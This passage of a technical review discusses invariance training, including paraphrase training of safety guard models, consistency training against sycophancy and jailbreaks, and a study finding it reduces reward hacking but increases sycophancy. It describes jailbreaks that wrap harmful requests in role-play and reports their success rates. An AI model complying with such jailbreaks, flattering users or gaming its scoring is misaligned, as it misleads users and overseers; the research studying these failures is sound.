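where pᵢ is the guard model's score for the i-th of the n versions. The choice of target turned out to be important. When they used the mean, verdicts rarely changed between paraphrases, but the scores drifted towards "safe". Some models no longer rated any response as confidently unsafe, and accuracy fell. This is a partial version of the trivial solution in which every input gets the same answer.

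Their preferred target depends on the shape of the distribution. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, they use the 25th percentile, so that the outliers do not make the response look safer. If a few score much lower, they use the 75th, and otherwise the 40th. The label flip rate below is the share of responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict:

| Guard model | Label flip rate | Accuracy on a separate safety test |
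|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

The flip rates are averages over three groups of responses, which the model had rated as confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe. Before training, Llama Guard 8B's rates in these groups were 50%, 83% and 0.25%. If most responses were in the confidently safe group, the model changed its verdict on far fewer of them overall than the 44.5% average suggests. Training cut the smaller ShieldGemma model's flip rate by four-fifths, but the model was still wrong about half the time.

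Pinneri and Louizos argue that the training must have changed the models' representations, because merely rescaling probabilities cannot improve accuracy. But the last-layer experiments showed that replacing a head can also improve accuracy, so better accuracy alone does not show that the representations changed. The training probably did alter the internal vectors, since it used LoRA adapters, but Pinneri and Louizos did not measure whether the vectors of paraphrases ended up closer together.

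### Both kinds of training on the same model

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared training for invariance in the representation with training for invariance in the output in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. Sycophancy here means choosing a wrong answer because the user has said they prefer it. A jailbreak wraps a harmful request in other text, such as a role-playing game, so that the model agrees to it. In both cases, T adds text that should not affect how the model responds.

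In the output version, they recorded the model's response to the plain prompt and trained the model to give the same response to the altered one. In the activation version, they minimised the average of

‖hₜ,ₗ(T(x)) − h⁰ₜ,ₗ(x)‖²

over the layers l and over the positions t at the end of the prompt where the two texts match. The vectors h⁰ come from the model as it was before training. This loss has no term that pushes different prompts apart, but it does not need one. The targets are fixed and differ from prompt to prompt, so a constant encoder could not match them all.

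On Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, both methods reduced sycophancy. Output training increased the distance between the activations for the plain and altered prompts. Activation training kept the activations close together but hardly reduced the output loss. The output training result resembles the invented move to (1.6, 1.1), in which the answers agree but the vectors end up further apart. Irpan and colleagues report the distance without a baseline, so part of the increase could come from the vectors growing larger overall.

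Output training prevented more jailbreaks than activation training, contrary to one of the researchers' initial expectations. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after output training and 38.1% after activation training. But the output-trained model answered only 75.5% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 88.3% for the activation-trained model. Combining the methods gave almost the same results as output training alone.

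Consistency training can also spread bad behaviour. Irpan and colleagues used only jailbreak prompts whose plain version the model had refused. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that the same methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but increased sycophancy, probably because sycophantic answers were already more consistent. When a smaller and a larger model labelled the same prompts, their label probabilities diverged about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy.

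### Keeping the nuisance in its own block

An encoder can keep information about a nuisance variable without letting it affect the head. *SplitJEPA* (Hua, Liu et al., 2026) divides the representation into an invariant block and a variant block. A robot's controller can use the invariant block to decide how to push a cube, while the variant block still records the camera's position for any task that needs it.

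They train the encoder on pairs of images that share the same content. One part of the loss penalises differences between the two invariant blocks, another rewards predicting later states from earlier ones, and a third prevents collapse by keeping the vectors varied. Under strong assumptions, including normally distributed hidden states, they prove that the prediction part recovers the whole state up to a rotation or reflection. If u is the content and v the nuisance, the invariant block is then

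r = Au + Bv.

For two images with the same content, the difference between the blocks is B(v − v′). Making this zero for every pair forces B to be zero if the differences v − v′ cover every direction in which the nuisance can vary.

In a simulated task of picking up a cube, changing the camera moved the invariant block by 0.18 times the distance between random images, and the variant block by 1.51 times that distance. In a simulated task of pushing the cube, a controller that used only the invariant block succeeded 99% of the time with the usual camera and 72% of the time with the camera rotated by 10 degrees. The best alternative encoder achieved 48% with the rotated camera. Without the invariance term, success under a combined change of camera and lighting fell from 65% to 16%, while success under normal conditions barely changed.

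Another test altered only the variant block, by setting it to zero or adding noise. The controller that used only the invariant block kept almost 100% of its performance. This was almost guaranteed, because that controller never receives the variant block, so the result does not show that the invariant block is unaffected by the camera. With the strongest noise, a controller that used both blocks kept 44% of its performance on pushing and 30% on picking up, which shows that it had come to depend on the variant block.

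### Losing differences that matter

In 2018, most research on deliberately misleading inputs studied models that reacted to tiny, irrelevant changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) described the opposite failure, in which a change to the input alters its correct label but the network's activations or output stay the same.

To find examples, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final vector holds a score for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and many other entries that don't affect the classification. If we combine the scores from a picture of a dog with the other entries from a picture of a teapot and run the network backwards, the resulting image looks like the teapot. Yet the classifier gives it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the dog. The classifier was about as accurate as ResNet18, so it was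 not unusually poor. A search on an ordinary network, ResNet152, found similar examples, with almost identical scores.

The network is reversible, so the full final vector is different for every image, and the excessive invariance appears only when the classifier discards everything except the scores. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute it to the usual training loss, which favours scores that predict the label but doesn't require them to depend on every relevant feature. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the unused entries and train the encoder to make that classifier fail, so that information about the label has to go into the scores.

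Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, treated the two failures as a trade-off. For example, if changing a few pixels turns a 3 into an 8, a classifier that keeps its answer under every change of that size will get one of the two digits wrong.

Paraphrase training can create the same problem when the pairs are not equivalent. In one of Pinneri and Louizos's examples, Llama Guard gave "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" a safety score of 0.50 and its listed paraphrase, "They should go back to their own country", a score of 0.02. Training reduced the gap to 0.13. But the second sentence is a familiar xenophobic remark and the first could come from a legal notice, so the original gap may have been correct. The model that filtered the paraphrases was also fairly unreliable.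 In a check against human ratings, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A stricter cut-off raised this to 92% but kept fewer than 7% of the genuine paraphrases.

The pushing term in a contrastive loss does not prevent this kind of blindness, because it usually compares an input with unrelated ones. Suppose an encoder gives "two weeks late" a similarity of 0.95 to both its paraphrase and "two weeks early", and 0.20 to an unrelated message. With τ = 0.1 and only the unrelated message to push away, the loss is about 0.0006. Adding "two weeks early" to the denominator raises the loss to 0.69.

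*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) applies this idea to 50,000 sentences. The training pulls the representation of "I will go to school" towards that of "I will probably go to school" and away from that of "I will not go to school". This should make negation easier to detect, but it could also hide the difference between a firm statement and a guess, which matters in a medical report.

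Some apparent failures to represent negation may come from how people compare vectors. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined encoders that match images with text and found that adding "not" moves the text vector by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The vector carries information about negation, but the usual similarity score uses it poorly. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) argues that contrastive training cannot correct this, because it never pushes the weight of an unwanted concept below zero. A search for a street without cars would then reward cars less instead of penalising them. For text encoders, Frias suggests that the unmatched tests described earlier may have led people to believe that embeddings cannot represent negation at all.

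### From one kind of change to another

Hua and colleagues' proof also shows why training on some transformations may not help with others. If brightness and camera angle always change by the same amount in the training pairs, the difference between them stays constant, so the encoder can store that difference in the invariant block without increasing the loss. If it does, dimming the lights without moving the camera changes the block's values.

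Rare or weak changes cause a milder version of the problem. If ε is the average squared disagreement between the invariant blocks and μ is the average squared change in the direction that varies least, the size of B is at most √(ε/μ). With ε = 0.01, this limit is 0.1 when μ is 1, but 0.5 when μ is 0.04.

Invariance can extend further than the proof guarantees. Hua and colleagues' training pairs varied the camera and the robot's movements, but not the lighting. When they dimmed the lights, their encoder's success rate on the harder task of picking up the cube fell only from 45% to 43%, while the best alternative encoder's fell from 32% to 10%. However, removing the invariance term had a less uniform effect on this task than on pushing, so something else in the training may explain the result. In language models, the directions that Ahtesham and Zhong learned also kept some of their advantage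 on kinds of paraphrase left out of training.

For code, the evidence covers new languages and new combinations of rewrites, but no new rewrites. He et al. trained encoders on single rewrites of Java and Python programs, then tested them on combinations of the same rewrites. Clone detection on rewritten C++ programs improved by 3.4 to 5.8 points, although the invariance training included no C++. Training on five of the six rewrites and testing on the sixth would show whether the encoders learn an invariance that extends to rewrites they weren't trained on.

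Pinneri and Louizos tested new kinds of change by rewriting responses as Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk. Of the 18 flip rates, one for each model and confidence group, 14 fell after training and four rose. Three of the four increases were among confidently safe responses, including a rise from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian 8B. Training also changes the scores that define the groups, so each group may contain different responses before and after.
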